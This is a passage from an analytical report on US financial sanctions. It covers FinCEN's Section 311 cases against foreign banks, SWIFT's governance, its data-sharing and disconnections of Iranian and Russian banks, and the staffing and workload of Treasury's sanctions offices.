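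A final rule also puts pressure on banks that FinCEN hasn't named. Suppose a bank in Oman makes dollar payments for Banque Misr's Dubai branches through an account at JPMorgan. If JPMorgan has reason to believe this, it must warn the Omani bank to stop. If the payments continue, JPMorgan must prevent them, if necessary by closing the Omani bank's account. But JPMorgan doesn't have to make the Omani bank promise to stop, and the Omani bank might well get the payments through by leaving out the branches' names, as BNP did for its Sudanese customers.

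### Section 311 and an OFAC listing compared

| | Section 311, fifth measure | OFAC's SDN List |
|---|---|---|
| Legal effect | American banks close the target's correspondent accounts, but its money is not frozen | US persons freeze the target's property and stop dealing with it |
| Speed | Binding only after a final rule takes effect, often many months later | Immediate |
| Evidence | Reasonable grounds for a money-laundering concern; can include secret information | Grounds for a listing under an executive order or law; can include secret information |
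| Chance to respond first | Yes, through public comments | No |
| Later review | The target can sue or ask FinCEN to repeal the rule | The target can sue or ask OFAC to remove its name |

The slower procedure can be useful when the target belongs to a friendly government. According to Mondaq's *Treasury Uses Financial Diplomacy To Increase Pressure On Iran*, the Treasury proposed a rule against Banque Misr's branches instead of sanctioning them at once because Egypt and the United Arab Emirates are American allies. The proposal gave both governments time to deal with the problem themselves.

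Congress has since given FinCEN two faster powers, one against Russian money laundering, in a 2021 defense law, and one against the fentanyl trade, added in 2024. Under either, FinCEN can, without first inviting comments, order American financial institutions to stop sending money to a target or receiving money from it. In June 2025 it used the fentanyl power against CIBanco, Intercam and Vector, three Mexican financial firms that denied the accusations. Mexican regulators took over their management within days.

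### Banco Delta Asia and North Korea's $25 million

Banco Delta Asia was a small bank in Macau, a Chinese territory with its own banking regulator. On September 15, 2005, the Treasury announced a Section 311 finding against it and proposed the fifth measure. It accused the bank of serving North Korean agencies and front companies for more than 20 years, and of accepting cash deposits that included counterfeit dollars. The bank denied knowingly doing anything wrong.

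Customers withdrew about a third of Banco Delta Asia's deposits within days. Before the end of the month, Macau's government had taken over the bank's management and frozen about 50 North Korea-linked accounts holding roughly $25 million. Section 311 gave the United States no power to freeze this money. Some account holders said their business was lawful, including Daedong Credit Bank, a foreign-managed bank in Pyongyang that had about $7 million at Banco Delta Asia.

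Banks elsewhere began to turn away North Korean customers, so North Korea lost much more than the use of $25 million. The total loss is hard to estimate because most of these banks had no reason to publish which accounts they had closed.

On September 19, four days after the finding was announced, North Korea promised to abandon its nuclear weapons in a joint statement from the six-party talks with the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea. It attended another round of talks in November, then refused to return while its money was frozen. It tested missiles in July 2006 and its first nuclear device that October.

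The talks resumed in December 2006. In February 2007 North Korea agreed to shut down its reactor at Yongbyon within 60 days, and the American negotiator, Christopher Hill, promised to resolve the Banco Delta Asia problem within 30.

Returning the money was much harder than getting Macau to freeze it. The Treasury issued its final rule against Banco Delta Asia in March 2007 but left Macau free to release the accounts. American officials then announced that the $25 million would go to a North Korean account at the Bank of China in Beijing. The Bank of China did not want the money, even with Washington's approval, and the North Korean negotiators went home. Macau unfroze the accounts in April, but North Korea insisted on a bank transfer, which would show that it could use the international financial system again. Wachovia, an American bank, considered handling the transfer but did not.

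In June the money finally went from Macau to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, then to Russia's central bank, and then to a small commercial bank in the Russian Far East where North Korea had an account. North Korea shut down the reactor in July, about three months late.

Juan Zarate, who worked on financial sanctions at the Treasury and then at the White House, presents the case as a success in his book *Treasury's War* (2013). There is good evidence that the measure hurt North Korea, which made the return of a fairly small sum its condition for nuclear talks. It is less clear that the pressure won a concession, because North Korea had already promised to give up its weapons before the measure could have had much effect, and the February 2007 agreement was only a first step toward keeping that promise.

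In *Meltdown* (2008), the journalist Mike Chinoy says the financial measures helped derail the talks. The timing supports him, but the joint statement was already in trouble a day after it came out, when North Korea said it wanted a civilian nuclear reactor before it would disarm. North Korea might also have tested a weapon whatever happened in Macau. The three-month delay in 2007 is easier to attribute to the Treasury's action, because by then both governments wanted the money returned but couldn't find a bank to take it.

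A government that wants to trade sanctions relief for concessions has to be able to deliver the relief. Washington could tell banks that one transfer was safe, but they still remembered what had happened to Banco Delta Asia. FinCEN didn't repeal its rule against the bank until August 2020, after the bank had challenged it in an American court.

### Banks that failed before the rule was final

In February 2018 FinCEN proposed the fifth measure against ABLV, one of the largest banks in Latvia. It accused the bank's managers of making money laundering a central part of the business and said its clients included people involved in North Korea's weapons programs. EnterpriseAM, citing the European Union's Single Resolution Board, reports that the proposal set off a sudden wave of withdrawals. Ten days after the proposal, the European Central Bank declared ABLV failing or likely to fail. The bank's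 shareholders soon voted to wind it up, weeks before the comment period was due to end.

An ABLV depositor had little reason to wait for FinCEN's decision. Withdrawing early would have caused some inconvenience if the rule never became final, but a depositor who stayed might be stuck with dollars that the bank could no longer pay out if it did. Other depositors could see this too, which gave each of them more reason to leave first. American banks faced a similar choice. National Law Review's *Operation Economic Outcast*, a guide to the Banque Misr proposal, advises banks with direct accounts to start planning an orderly closure without waiting for the final rule.

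MBaer, a private bank in Zurich, closed even faster, though FinCEN's proposal was only part of the cause. Finma, the Swiss regulator, had been investigating MBaer since 2024 and had already ordered its liquidation, which the bank was appealing. In February 2026 FinCEN proposed to cut MBaer off over alleged links to Iran, Russia and Venezuelan corruption. The next day the bank dropped its appeal and Finma's order took effect, according to Bloomberg's *Swiss Bank MBaer Gets Shut Down Over Alleged Sanction Breach*.

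MBaer had to close even though it said it had enough assets to repay everyone in full. Because of the American action and the loss of its license, it could pay each client only up to 100,000 Swiss francs for the time being. *MBaer* (2026), a report by the Swiss news site finews, puts the end of the planned liquidation in 2035 and says that shareholders stand to keep more money than expected.

### What the courts required in the FBME case

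FBME was licensed in Tanzania but did most of its business in Cyprus. FinCEN's *Imposition of Special Measure Against FBME Bank Ltd* (2014) proposed the fifth measure against the bank in July. FinCEN later summarized its concerns, saying that FBME helped customers with money laundering, terrorist financing, sanctions evasion and other crimes, and that its weak controls let customers send a large volume of obscured payments through the United States. The Cypriot central bank took control of FBME's branch within days of the proposal.

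FBME sued after FinCEN issued a final rule in July 2015. Christopher Cooper, a federal judge in Washington, blocked the rule the day before it would have taken effect. He thought FBME was likely to show that FinCEN had not shared enough of its unclassified evidence for the bank to respond. FinCEN also seemed not to have properly considered milder options, such as letting the accounts stay open with conditions.

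FinCEN released more documents, took more comments and issued a new final rule in March 2016. Cooper sent it back again that September. FinCEN had relied partly on suspicious activity reports, which American banks file when a transaction might be illegal. FBME had objected that banks file many of these out of caution, and that a large total means little unless it is compared with totals for similar banks. Cooper found that FinCEN hadn't given a meaningful answer. After it supplied one, he upheld the rule in April 2017.

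FinCEN therefore has to disclose the unclassified evidence it relies on, explain why it rejected obvious alternatives, and answer serious objections. It can keep classified evidence from the bank and show it only to the judge, and it does not have to prove at trial that the bank laundered money. These requirements are fairly modest, but FinCEN took almost three years from its first proposal to meet them. FBME gained little from the delay, because Cyprus had revoked the license of the bank's branch there in December 2015.

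### Banque Misr's branches in the Emirates

On August 28, 2026, FinCEN proposed the fifth measure against Banque Misr's five branches in the United Arab Emirates, as part of the Treasury's wider campaign against Iran's banking links. The branches have about $6 billion in assets and three direct correspondent accounts in the United States. FinCEN identified 103 of their customers as potential front companies for Iran. These customers moved about $1.8 billion through the branches between January 2024 and June 2026.

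FinCEN named three of these companies. Together they account for about $62 million, or 3 percent of the total. The public evidence for them varies.

| Company | Payments through the branches | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alpa Trading | Over $32 million, 2024–2025 | OFAC listed it in September 2025 for supporting a man who worked for Iran's defense ministry |
| Naba Alzaki Raw Materials Trading | Over $29 million, March–July 2025 | OFAC listed it in July 2026 for operating in Iran's financial sector |
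| Midas Oil Trading | Over $1 million, January 2025 | Press reports that it launders money for Iran's supreme leader |

The branches couldn't have caught Naba Alzaki by checking its name against OFAC's list, because OFAC added it a year after the payments. They would have had to work out who was behind the company, which is reasonable to expect of a bank with many such customers but harder than checking a list.

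The suspected payments also seem to have slowed. FinCEN attributes about $520 million to the most recent 12 months, or $43 million a month, which leaves about $71 million a month for the 18 months before that. The branches may have improved their controls, or Iran may have moved some of its business to another bank.

FinCEN seems to have learned from the FBME case. It explained why it rejected each milder measure. Its main reason was that front companies would make any extra information about the sender misleading. It also compared the suspected payments with the branches' assets and called the percentage "concerningly high". But it gave no figures for other banks, so an outsider can't tell how unusual the branches were.

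In its *Statement regarding Branches of Banque Misr operating in the UAE* (2026), issued the next day, the Central Bank of the UAE ordered an urgent examination of the branches, including a detailed review of payments by the companies named in the American announcement. It also said it expected its banks to respect the laws of countries whose financial institutions they use for payments, which for dollar payments means following American rules.

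The Egyptian and Emirati central banks announced on August 30 that they were cooperating, according to The National's *Banque Misr branches in Emirates conducting business as usual* (2026). Banque Misr said it was fully committed to its Emirati branches, according to Egypt Independent's *Banque Misr says UAE branches operating normally* (2026). But on September 22, Khaleej Times' *National Bank of Egypt to take over Banque Misr's UAE branches* (2026) reported that the Emirati central bank had preliminarily approved the sale of the branches to another Egyptian state-owned bank.

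FinCEN's proposal applies to the branches "of Banque Misr", so if the sale is completed, the rule might not apply to anything, even though the Egyptian government would still own the business. FinCEN could rewrite the definition if it thought only the name had changed. Motaz El Dreny, a consultant interviewed by EnterpriseAM, called the sale a "purely political solution" and thought Washington had probably heard about it in advance.

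The comment period closed on October 1. EnterpriseAM found no final rule or amendment by October 13, and the rule was still a proposal in early November. Losing these branches would do Egypt little financial harm, since they make up less than 5 percent of Banque Misr's assets and income, and the rating agency Fitch expected only a limited effect on the bank's credit rating. Targeting only the branches spares Banque Misr's customers in Cairo but also makes the threat to the parent bank fairly small.

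### United Bank Limited's branches in the Emirates

On December 2, 2026, FinCEN proposed the same measure against the Emirati branches of United Bank Limited, one of Pakistan's largest banks. It estimated that they had processed over $775 million since January 2024 for companies that might belong to Iranian networks. Daily Pakistan's *Are UBL’s Pakistan Operations Protected from the Proposed US Restrictions* puts the number of suspected companies at about 18 and the branches' assets at $3.8 billion. The suspected payments equaled about 20 percent of assets, compared with 30 percent at Banque Misr's branches. These percentages compare almost three years of payments with assets at one moment, so they give only a rough sense of scale.

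On the same day, OFAC sanctioned Omer Farooq Butt, a client manager at a Dubai branch. Treasury accused him of using fraudulent documents and inside information to help Iranian networks, according to its release, which is reproduced in Eurasia Review's *Operation Economic Outcast Targets UAE Branches Of Pakistan-Based Bank*. The sanctions immediately froze any assets he had under American jurisdiction, while the branches could keep their dollar accounts for the time being.

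The Emirati central bank was better prepared than in August. It had already spent several weeks examining the branches, focusing on the companies and employees that Washington later named, which suggests it had some warning. According to WAM's *CBUAE issues statement regarding branches of United Bank Limited operating in UAE* (2026), the central bank found violations of the rules against money laundering and terrorist financing and told the bank to take legal action against the employees concerned. It kept the branches open but said it would consider penalties against the bank.

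Khaleej Times' *UBL's UAE branches to stay open* (2026) reports that United Bank Limited started its own investigation and promised to respond during the comment period. Its customers have a lot at stake, since about 1.8 million Pakistanis live in the Emirates and workers there sent $8.81 billion home in the year to June 2026, according to Arab News' *US Treasury moves to block UAE branches of Pakistan’s United Bank Limited*. Pakistan has also been mediating between Washington and Tehran, so its government has something to offer the United States, much as Turkey's did in the Halkbank case. The rule is still a proposal, and with 30 days for comments, FinCEN is unlikely to issue a final version before January 2027.

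## SWIFT: its legal status, its data and its disconnections

FinCEN can close a foreign bank's accounts in New York by issuing its own regulation, but it has no such power over SWIFT, a Belgian company that follows European Union sanctions law. The United States has nevertheless searched SWIFT's records since 2001, and its pressure has twice helped disconnect Iranian banks from the network.

### A cooperative under Belgian law

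About 2,400 of the financial institutions that use SWIFT own it and elect its 25 directors, who come from banks around the world. SWIFT's general counsel told a Belgian parliamentary committee that roughly every three days the network carries messages for transfers equal in value to a year of world economic output, according to the committee's report by Vermeersch and Piedboeuf (2025), *Wetsvoorstel houdende het toezicht op aanbieders van financiële berichtendiensten*.

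SWIFT has limited freedom to turn customers away. In the 1990s it refused to admit La Poste, the French postal company, because La Poste was not a traditional bank. The European Commission concluded that SWIFT had a monopoly in international payment messages, and in 1997 SWIFT agreed to change its membership rules.

Governments often disagree about which banks to sanction. SWIFT says it can't choose which country's sanctions to follow and, as a Belgian company, must follow EU regulations. The Belgian government has confirmed this. If the United States blocks a bank and the EU does not, American banks must stop dealing with it, but SWIFT can keep carrying the bank's messages to everyone else.

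The central banks of the G10's eleven member countries oversee SWIFT together with the European Central Bank. The National Bank of Belgium leads this oversight. The Federal Reserve takes part, but this gives Washington little say over who may use the network, because the overseers mainly deal with operational risks. Financial Forum's *Swift cooperative oversight group operational risks high-level expectations (HLE)* lists their five expectations, which cover risk management, information security, reliability, technology planning and communication with users. A wider forum, set up in 2012, also included the central banks of China and Russia.

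For decades the overseers could only try to persuade SWIFT. Belgium passed a law in April 2025 that makes some of their requirements enforceable, as Vincent Versluys of the National Bank of Belgium explains in *The 2025 financial and market infrastructures and payment services report* (2025). The law was due to take effect in early 2026. It lets the National Bank demand information from SWIFT and enforce rules on its management and security. Its purpose is to keep payment systems working, and decisions about sanctions remain with the EU.

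### How the Treasury got the data

In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force asked SWIFT for access to its records to help trace laundered money. SWIFT refused. It compared itself to a telephone company and said that investigators should ask the banks that sent and received the payments.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT for messages stored in the United States, under its Terrorist Finance Tracking Program. The Treasury could use the messages only against terrorism and its financing. SWIFT's data center in Virginia duplicated the European one, so the Treasury could obtain the details of a transfer from Madrid to Warsaw without asking a European court, even if no American bank had taken part.

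The program was secret until the *New York Times* revealed it in June 2006. SWIFT then had to answer to European privacy authorities for obeying an American order. Belgium's data protection commission found that year that SWIFT had broken Belgian privacy law. But in December 2008, as SWIFT (2008) announced, the commission concluded after a longer review that the company complied with Belgian law and had been obliged to obey the subpoenas.

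From January 1, 2010, SWIFT processed and stored messages in two separate zones, one in the EU and one in the United States, so a message from Madrid to Warsaw no longer left a copy in Virginia. The US Treasury now needed Europe's agreement to get such messages.

The European Parliament rejected the first agreement but accepted a revised one, which took effect in August 2010. Moving the servers had given the Europeans something to bargain with. They won limits on how the Treasury could use the data and the right for European investigators to request searches.

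### From a request to a search

The 2010 agreement has separate rules for sending data to the Treasury and for searching it. The Treasury requests data by broad category, such as certain types of payment message from certain countries over a certain period. It must explain why it needs the data to fight terrorism, keep the request as narrow as possible, and leave out payments within the EU's own euro transfer system.

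Europol, the EU's police agency, checks whether the request meets these conditions. The European Parliament had insisted that Europol be able to block transfers, according to Agence Europe's *Commission welcomes transatlantic cooperation in terrorist finance tracking*. If Europol approves, SWIFT has to send the data.

Treasury analysts may search the data only if existing information gives them reason to believe a person is connected to terrorism. They may not automatically scan all the messages for suspicious patterns. Independent overseers, including one appointed by the European Commission, review the searches and can stop them. The Treasury must delete data within five years if no search has extracted it.

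Suppose police in Lyon suspect a man of paying for someone to join a terrorist group in Syria. They send his name and account number to the US Treasury through Europol, with their reasons. The Treasury finds that he sent money to two people in Turkey and passes their details back to Lyon. The Treasury had his payment messages only because it had received a large batch of data from France, most of it about people nobody suspected. The agreement protects those people mainly by limiting searches, since their data is already in the United States.

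The Treasury can't use the program to look for Iranian oil sales or purchases of weapons parts unless they are connected to terrorism. For most sanctions work it needs other sources, such as reports from banks.

These limits apply only to data that the Treasury obtains under the agreement. In 2013, leaked documents suggested that the US National Security Agency had been accessing SWIFT's network outside the agreement. The European Parliament called for the agreement to be suspended, but the European Commission said it had found no breach and kept the agreement in force.

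### What the searches have found

European investigators have made growing use of the program, according to the European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022):

| Review | Months covered | European requests | Requests a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 15 | 2.5 |
| Second | 20 | 94 | 4.7 |
| Third | 17 | 70 | 4.1 |
| Fourth | 22 | 192 | 8.7 |
| Fifth | 35 | 402 | 11.5 |
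| Sixth (December 2018 to November 2021) | 36 | 508 | 14.1 |

The average search has become less productive. The 508 requests in the sixth period led to 47,845 leads, or about 94 each, compared with about 175 in the fifth. The Treasury found nothing in 202 cases. An empty result can still help police rule something out, but investigators may also have started sending weaker requests as they got used to the program.

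In the sixth period, the Treasury also gave European authorities 10,884 leads they had not requested. Some of the program's leads have helped in investigations of attacks in Vienna, Stockholm, Barcelona and Turku.

A lead is only information for an investigator to follow up, so these totals are a poor guide to how many plots the program stopped. The European Commission calls the program "key and efficient", based largely on examples from the Treasury, Europol and national authorities. Its reviewers also checked a random sample of searches, but they did so to see whether analysts had followed the rules. The examples are good evidence that the data sometimes helped, but it is much harder to judge from them how often police would have found the same connection by asking a suspect's bank.

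Belgium, where SWIFT is based, hasn't always had the access to SWIFT data that Washington negotiated. During the debate on the 2025 law, the Belgian legislator Vincent Van Quickenborne recalled that SWIFT had refused a request for information about Russian transactions after the invasion of Ukraine.

### Pressure in place of an order

The US government can't order SWIFT to drop a customer, but it can threaten SWIFT, its directors and the banks they work for. SWIFT has equipment and staff in the United States. A director who works for a bank in Frankfurt or Tokyo may travel to America or own property there, and the bank almost certainly needs dollar accounts in New York.

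A threat to bar a few SWIFT directors from the United States is easier to believe than a threat by the Treasury to freeze SWIFT's American assets. A freeze could disrupt payments for thousands of banks, including American ones, while barring directors would do far less damage at home. SWIFT has been planning to replace its board with a smaller one that includes independent directors, who might have less to lose. But SWIFT would still be owned by banks, most of which need dollars.

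### Iran in 2012

United Against Nuclear Iran, an advocacy group founded by several former American officials, began the campaign to remove Iranian banks from SWIFT. On January 30, 2012, it wrote to SWIFT that Iran was using the network to finance its nuclear program. Three days later, the Senate Banking Committee approved a bill that would have let the US government sanction SWIFT if it kept serving Iranian banks.

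In March the EU prohibited SWIFT from serving the Iranian banks on its own sanctions list, and SWIFT disconnected them. Its chief executive called the step "extraordinary and unprecedented". Iranian banks that the EU had not sanctioned could stay connected, though some accounts say that all Iranian banks lost access.

A May 2012 Reuters report, quoted by the sanctions database OpenSanctions, says that European regulators acted because of the Senate bill. This probably overstates the bill's influence, since the EU had its own concerns about Iran's nuclear program and had already agreed in January to stop buying Iranian oil. American pressure may have affected the timing of the policy more than its direction.

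That August, Congress put the threat into a law that let the president sanction companies providing messaging services to certain Iranian banks. The law exempted companies that had cut those banks off because their own country's law required it, so SWIFT was safe as long as the EU's prohibition stayed in place. In January 2016, after the nuclear agreement with Iran, the EU took many of the banks off its list and SWIFT reconnected them.

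### A refusal in 2014 and a suspension in 2018

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, some politicians wanted SWIFT to cut off Russian banks too. SWIFT (2014) said it had received calls to disconnect institutions and entire countries, most recently Israel and Russia. It would not respond to "individual calls and pressure", according to PYMNTS's *SWIFT Says It “Has No Authority” To Unplug Russia Or Israel*. The European Parliament had passed a non-binding resolution on the subject, but SWIFT disconnected nobody.

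American pressure on SWIFT was harder to resist in 2018. President Trump left the Iran agreement in May and moved to restore American sanctions. In August the EU prohibited European companies from complying with those sanctions. The EU did not itself prohibit serving the reconnected Iranian banks, so SWIFT could no longer rely on the exception in the 2012 American law.

In November, as the United States reimposed the last of its sanctions, SWIFT suspended certain Iranian banks. It called the decision regrettable and gave financial stability as its reason. If SWIFT had said it was complying with the sanctions, it would have been admitting to a breach of EU law.

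SWIFT's stated reason for the suspension may have been sincere, because American sanctions on SWIFT could have disrupted payments around the world. But the timing makes American pressure by far the most likely cause, although SWIFT describes the suspension as an isolated event.

SWIFT's suspension of Iranian banks in November 2018 doesn't show that the United States could get it to suspend the banks of a major economy. Many European companies had already left Iran by then, so few of SWIFT's members had much to lose. Suspending Chinese banks would affect a large share of world trade, and the members might well resist a demand to do it.

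### Russia in 2022

On February 26, 2022, two days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States, the European Commission and several allies announced that they would remove selected Russian banks from SWIFT. In early March the EU adopted a regulation that named seven Russian banks, and SWIFT disconnected them ten days later, this time without anyone having to threaten it. SWIFT also removed several Belarusian banks under a separate regulation.

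The EU's SWIFT measures left out Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and Gazprombank, which handled many payments for natural gas. Russia had supplied more than 40 percent of the EU's gas imports the year before. The Becker Friedman Institute points out that the measures were unusual because they would also hurt America's European allies.

SWIFT doesn't monitor or control what its users send, so the EU could not easily have told it to carry messages about gas but stop the rest. The EU protected energy payments by leaving whole banks connected. This meant a Russian machinery importer could also use Gazprombank's connection if a foreign bank would accept the payment. In June the EU added Sberbank and two other banks to the list of those cut off from SWIFT, but not Gazprombank.

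| | Iran, 2012 | Iran, 2018 | Russia, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU order to SWIFT | Yes | No | Yes |
| American role | Threatened legislation against SWIFT | Threatened sanctions while the EU objected | Joint decision with the EU and others |
| Banks affected | Those on the EU's list | Certain Iranian banks | Seven in March, three more in June |
| What stayed open | Banks not on the EU's list | Banks SWIFT did not suspend | Gazprombank and other banks not on the list |
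| Later change | Many banks reconnected in 2016 | Some came under an EU ban again in 2025 | The EU added more banks in 2025 |

### Iranian banks since September 2025

UN sanctions on Iran returned on September 28, 2025. The next day the EU restored its own, including asset freezes on Iran's central bank and major commercial banks. EU law again prohibits SWIFT from serving those banks.

The change probably made little difference to banks that SWIFT had suspended in 2018, since SWIFT's history of its disconnections does not mention reconnecting them. But SWIFT made the 2018 decision itself and could have reversed it. Now it cannot reconnect a bank on the list until the EU lifts the prohibition, even if the United States drops its objections.

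### What losing SWIFT adds

The legal scholar Joanna Caytas has compared losing access to SWIFT with crossing the nuclear threshold. The comparison fits a bank that still has good correspondent accounts much better than one that has already lost them.

Suppose an Iranian bank has a euro account in Frankfurt and loses only its access to SWIFT. It can try to send payment orders by fax or secure email, but the Frankfurt bank has to verify each order and type it in. If that takes 15 minutes per order, 1,000 payments a day would need 250 hours of work, or about 31 full-time employees. The Frankfurt bank would probably keep processing large payments and stop processing small ones.

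A bank that loses SWIFT also has to find another way to reach its correspondents in every currency, while a bank that loses only its dollar accounts can still use SWIFT to pay in euros or yen.

People often cite Iran in 2012 as proof of how much SWIFT matters. Its crude oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.5 million in 2012. But several other measures hit Iran at around the same time:

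- The United States threatened foreign banks with the loss of their correspondent accounts if they handled certain oil payments through Iran's central bank.
- The EU stopped buying Iranian oil, with a full ban from July.
- European insurers could no longer cover tankers carrying it.
- The EU froze the assets of the same Iranian banks that lost SWIFT, so European banks could not have carried out most of their orders anyway.

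Any of these could have reduced oil exports without the disconnection. Oil exports are also a poor measure of its effect, because a refiner might pay $100 million for one cargo, and a bank can easily process that single payment by hand. The damage should be greatest among small importers with many payments, but their troubles are harder to separate from the collapse of Iran's currency that year.

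Iran wanted its banks back on SWIFT, and their return was an important part of the nuclear agreement. But most large European banks avoided Iranian business even after the reconnection in 2016, partly because they feared the remaining American sanctions. Iranian banks could send them messages over SWIFT, but the European banks didn't have to open accounts for them.

Rosselkhozbank, a Russian state bank that finances farming, lost access to SWIFT in June 2022. The United States wanted Russian grain exports to continue, and JPMorgan processed some payments for the bank in 2023 with Washington's approval. A willing correspondent bank could therefore handle some payments without SWIFT, but this was a poor substitute for ordinary access. Russia kept demanding that the EU reconnect Rosselkhozbank and gave the lack of progress as one reason for leaving the Black Sea grain agreement in July 2023.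 In August it said that the JPMorgan channel had closed.

The Becker Friedman Institute's figures on lost correspondent accounts can't isolate the effect of losing access to SWIFT, because many of the Russian banks in the data lost access while also facing asset freezes and American sanctions. A better test would compare banks under the same sanctions, some with access to SWIFT and some without.

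In July 2025 the EU extended its SWIFT ban on certain Russian banks to a ban on all transactions with them. Until then, a European company could still deal with some of those banks if it found another way to send the instructions. The EU seems to have decided that cutting off messages alone allowed too much business to continue.

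## The Treasury offices that turn payment data into sanctions

An American bank can stop a payment to an Iranian front company only if somebody has worked out who is behind the company. That job falls mainly to the US Treasury's Office of Terrorism and Financial Intelligence (TFI), which includes OFAC, and to FinCEN, a Treasury bureau that reports to the head of TFI but has its own budget. Together they had funding for about 980 staff in fiscal year 2026, which ended in September.

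The United States had the hubs long before it created TFI in 2004. OFAC dates from 1950 and FinCEN from 1990. In 2003 the Treasury lost most of its investigators when the Customs Service and the Secret Service moved to the new Department of Homeland Security. TFI brought OFAC, FinCEN and the work against terrorist financing under one senior official and added an intelligence office.

Most large dollar payments already went through New York in 2000, when OFAC's main list had fewer than 1,000 names. The growth of sanctions since then fits Farrell and Newman's argument that a state needs suitable institutions as well as a hub. But the attacks of September 11, 2001 also gave politicians new reasons to use sanctions, so this growth can't confirm the argument on its own.

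### What each office does

| Office | Main work | Activity in fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OFAC | Writes sanctions rules, lists targets, issues licenses, fines violators | Four new or modified sanctions programs |
| Office of Intelligence and Analysis | Supplies intelligence about targets' finances | 931 raw intelligence reports and 911 finished analyses |
| Office of Terrorist Financing and Financial Crimes | Develops policy and deals with foreign governments | More than 500 meetings and other contacts with foreign officials |
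| FinCEN | Collects banks' reports and applies Section 311 | 4.8 million suspicious activity reports received and about 540 analyses sent out |

These figures come from the U.S. Treasury's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2027* and FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Treasury's Office of Terrorism and Financial Intelligence (TFI) requested $252.9 million for 2027, less than 3 percent of what BNP Paribas paid in its 2014 settlement.

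The Treasury needs so few people because banks do most of the searching at their own expense. About 335,000 financial institutions and other filers send reports to FinCEN, and American banks check their payments against OFAC's list. A government that controlled a hub but couldn't make its users do this work would need a far larger staff.

### From a suspicious payment to a listing

On June 6, 2025, OFAC sanctioned more than 30 people and companies tied to three Iranian brothers, Mansour, Nasser and Fazlolah Zarringhalam (Oaks, 2025, *FinCEN Releases Data Showing $9 Billion In Iranian Shadow Banking Activity*). The Treasury accused the brothers of laundering billions of dollars through Iranian exchange houses and foreign front companies. OFAC doesn't publish its evidence files, but most cases go through similar stages.

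Suppose an American bank notices that a Dubai trading company keeps receiving millions of dollars from a Hong Kong company that has no website and shares its address with many other companies. The bank normally has 30 days to send FinCEN a suspicious activity report, and it must not tell the customer. One report like this proves very little, but it becomes useful when an analyst finds the same address or trading partner in reports from other banks.

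FinCEN can also ask for information, and in fiscal year 2025 it made 539 requests to its counterparts abroad. It also asked American institutions about 6,883 suspects on behalf of investigators and got 64,259 positive responses. The Treasury's intelligence office can add information from American spy agencies and, in terrorism cases, from SWIFT data.

OFAC's investigators then put together an evidence file, which has to connect each target to the wording of a law or executive order. In the Zarringhalam case they used Executive Order 13902, which covers several sectors of Iran's economy, including finance. An exchange house in Tehran is easy to fit under that order. For a front company in Dubai, the file might have to show that the brothers controlled it, for example through its registration papers or its managers' messages. OFAC needs only reason to believe this, not the proof a criminal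 court would require.

Treasury lawyers check whether the evidence supports each listing and would survive a lawsuit. The order also requires the Treasury to consult the State Department, which may worry about the reaction of a friendly government. The Justice Department may want a delay if a listing would alert the suspects in a criminal investigation.

OFAC gives targets no warning because they could move their money before American banks freeze it. According to the Treasury, the Zarringhalam front companies had handled billions of dollars in illicit oil sales since 2022, about three years before OFAC listed them.

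On the same day, FinCEN replaced a 2018 advisory on Iran with new guidance describing the warning signs banks should look for. This should produce more reports and help OFAC find more targets. OFAC can also use guidance as a threat. On October 5, 2026, it warned foreign banks that it could sanction them at any time, without notice, if they kept dealing with sanctioned Iranian banks, according to The National Law Review.

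After a listing, OFAC handles requests for exceptions. A general license allows a type of transaction for everyone, while a specific license lets one applicant do something otherwise forbidden, such as recover a frozen payment. In August and September 2026, OFAC suspended several general licenses for Iran, then said it would deny applications for specific licenses by default, as Legal 500 reports.

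A sanctioned company can ask OFAC to remove it from the sanctions list by arguing that the evidence was wrong or that circumstances have changed. It might show that it has replaced its managers or that the sanctioned owner has sold his shares. OFAC can send questions and wait for answers, and its rules set no deadline for a decision. A company that does most of its business in dollars may fail before OFAC decides.

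### Staff and workload

The Becker Friedman Institute puts the number of names on OFAC's main list at nearly 20,000, which is roughly 20 times the total in 2000 and twice the total in October 2021. TFI's staff grew by 27 percent between fiscal years 2021 and 2025.

| Fiscal year | TFI staff | TFI appropriation | FinCEN staff | FinCEN appropriation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 559 | $175.0m | | |
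| 2023 | 590 | $216.1m | | |
| 2025 | 708 | $227.8m | 259 | $190.2m |
| 2026 | 709 | $237.7m | 273 | $185.2m |
| 2027 (requested) | 715 | $252.9m | 314 | $210.2m |

The FinCEN figures come from the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN FY 2027 BIB*, a budget summary. All staff figures are full-time equivalents, and TFI's total doesn't separate OFAC from the other offices.

Each new name on OFAC's sanctions list can bring license applications, questions from banks, a request for removal or a lawsuit. The Treasury says the annual rate of new sanctions has risen more than 1,000 percent since the September 11 attacks. A list twice as long doesn't necessarily need twice the staff, though, because OFAC doesn't reinvestigate every name each year.

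OFAC handles its cases on a system called OASIS, which the Treasury describes as near the end of its life and unable to keep up. Most of OFAC's technology budget goes to maintaining old systems and paying for fixed services. The Treasury made these claims in a budget request, so it had a reason to stress the problem. Still, the planned spending is modest, as the *FY 2027 Departmental Offices Salaries and Expenses Summary of Capital Investments* puts spending on OFAC's main technology systems at $3.9 million in 2025, $9.8 million in 2026 and $6.4 million in 2027.

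The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2020 that the Treasury had received more money for sanctions work but had trouble hiring. The Treasury's own review in October 2021 recommended giving every sanctions program a clear policy goal and investing in sanctions staff and technology. OFAC did not begin developing a replacement for OASIS until April 2025.

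According to the Treasury's published performance measures, it released 99 percent of new sanctions listings on time and without errors in 2025. It aims to publish the rules that explain new programs within four months of an executive order or law, but it never met that deadline in 2022 or 2023, and met it in 75 percent of cases in 2024 and 2025. None of the measures covers how long people wait for a license or for removal from the list, so OFAC could meet its targets while those requests pile up.

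OFAC's tougher policy on Iran licenses could increase or reduce this workload. Refusing an application is probably quicker than negotiating the terms of a license, but without a general license, people who previously needed no permission have to apply.

FinCEN struggles with the volume of suspicious activity reports, receiving about 18,500 per employee in 2025. Other agencies do most of the searching of its records. They and FinCEN's other authorized users ran 63.9 million searches that year, more than 61 million of them through connections to their own systems.

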